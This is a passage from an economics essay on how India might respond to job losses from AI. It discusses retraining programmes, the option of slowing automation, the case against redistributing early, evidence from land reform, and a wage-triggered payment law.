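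Governments and AI companies both favour retraining. Since 2015, Singapore has given all citizens over the age of 25 credit to spend on courses, and in 2024 it added a much larger sum for those aged 40 and over. India started a large national training scheme in 2015, but an official audit found that fewer than half of the people certified on its short courses had got jobs through the scheme. David McKenzie's 2017 review of training programmes in developing countries found that they raised employment by only about two percentage points on average. Gupta and Singh report that AI courses in India reach fewer than 200,000 people a year, while the industry says it needs a million more skilled workers. More courses would help fill those jobs but would not create work for everyone else, and nobody knows which office skills will still be valuable in ten years.

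Gupta and Singh also want India to control how fast AI replaces people. They ask whether, and how soon, the country should let automated looms replace the handloom weavers of Varanasi. India tried to protect workers this way when it reserved certain products for small firms. Employment grew faster once the reservations ended, so the policy had probably prevented more jobs than it saved. The result could be different for AI if it creates fewer new jobs than larger factories did after the reservations ended. Delay can still help people close to retirement, but it could leave their children worse off if it keeps them in the same trade.

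### The case against early redistribution

Some economists think governments should wait to redistribute until AI has produced larger gains, because taxes that reduce investment could make everybody poorer later. Suppose a household's income of 1,000 rupees would grow by 3 percent a year without the tax and by 2.5 percent with it. After 20 years, its income would be 1,806 rupees without the tax and 1,639 with it. A transfer equal to a tenth of the lower income would raise it to 1,803 rupees, almost the same as without the tax.

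The example assumes that the household's income grows as fast as the economy, which is the point in dispute. If AI raises profits while wages stay at 1,000 rupees, faster growth does not help a family that lives on wages. Not all taxes reduce investment this much, either. A tax on profits that come from scarcity alone should reduce it less than a tax on every new data centre.

Indian land reform offers some support for the worry about lost output. Ghatak and Roy found that yields of six major crops were about 9 percent lower after each additional law limiting farm size. They suspect the laws split farms into plots that were too small. But states passed these laws for political reasons that may also have affected farming, and officials redistributed so little land that such a large effect is hard to explain. Ghatak and Roy report that earlier work by Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess linked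 land reform as a whole to lower poverty, mainly through tenancy reform and the end of the zamindari system.

Poor targeting is a stronger objection. Nobody can yet say with confidence who has lost work to AI, so early payments could go to people who would have lost their jobs anyway, or to groups that lobby well. India's support for farmers shows how long a poorly targeted benefit can last. Paying everybody avoids having to choose, but requires either very small payments or very high taxes.

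A government could instead pass a law now that would start payments only if wages stayed below a certain share of national income for several years. Companies would know the rules before they invested, and displaced workers would not have to wait for a new political coalition. But a national average could look healthy while young graduates or clerical workers did badly, so the law would also need to track pay and hiring among the groups most exposed to AI.
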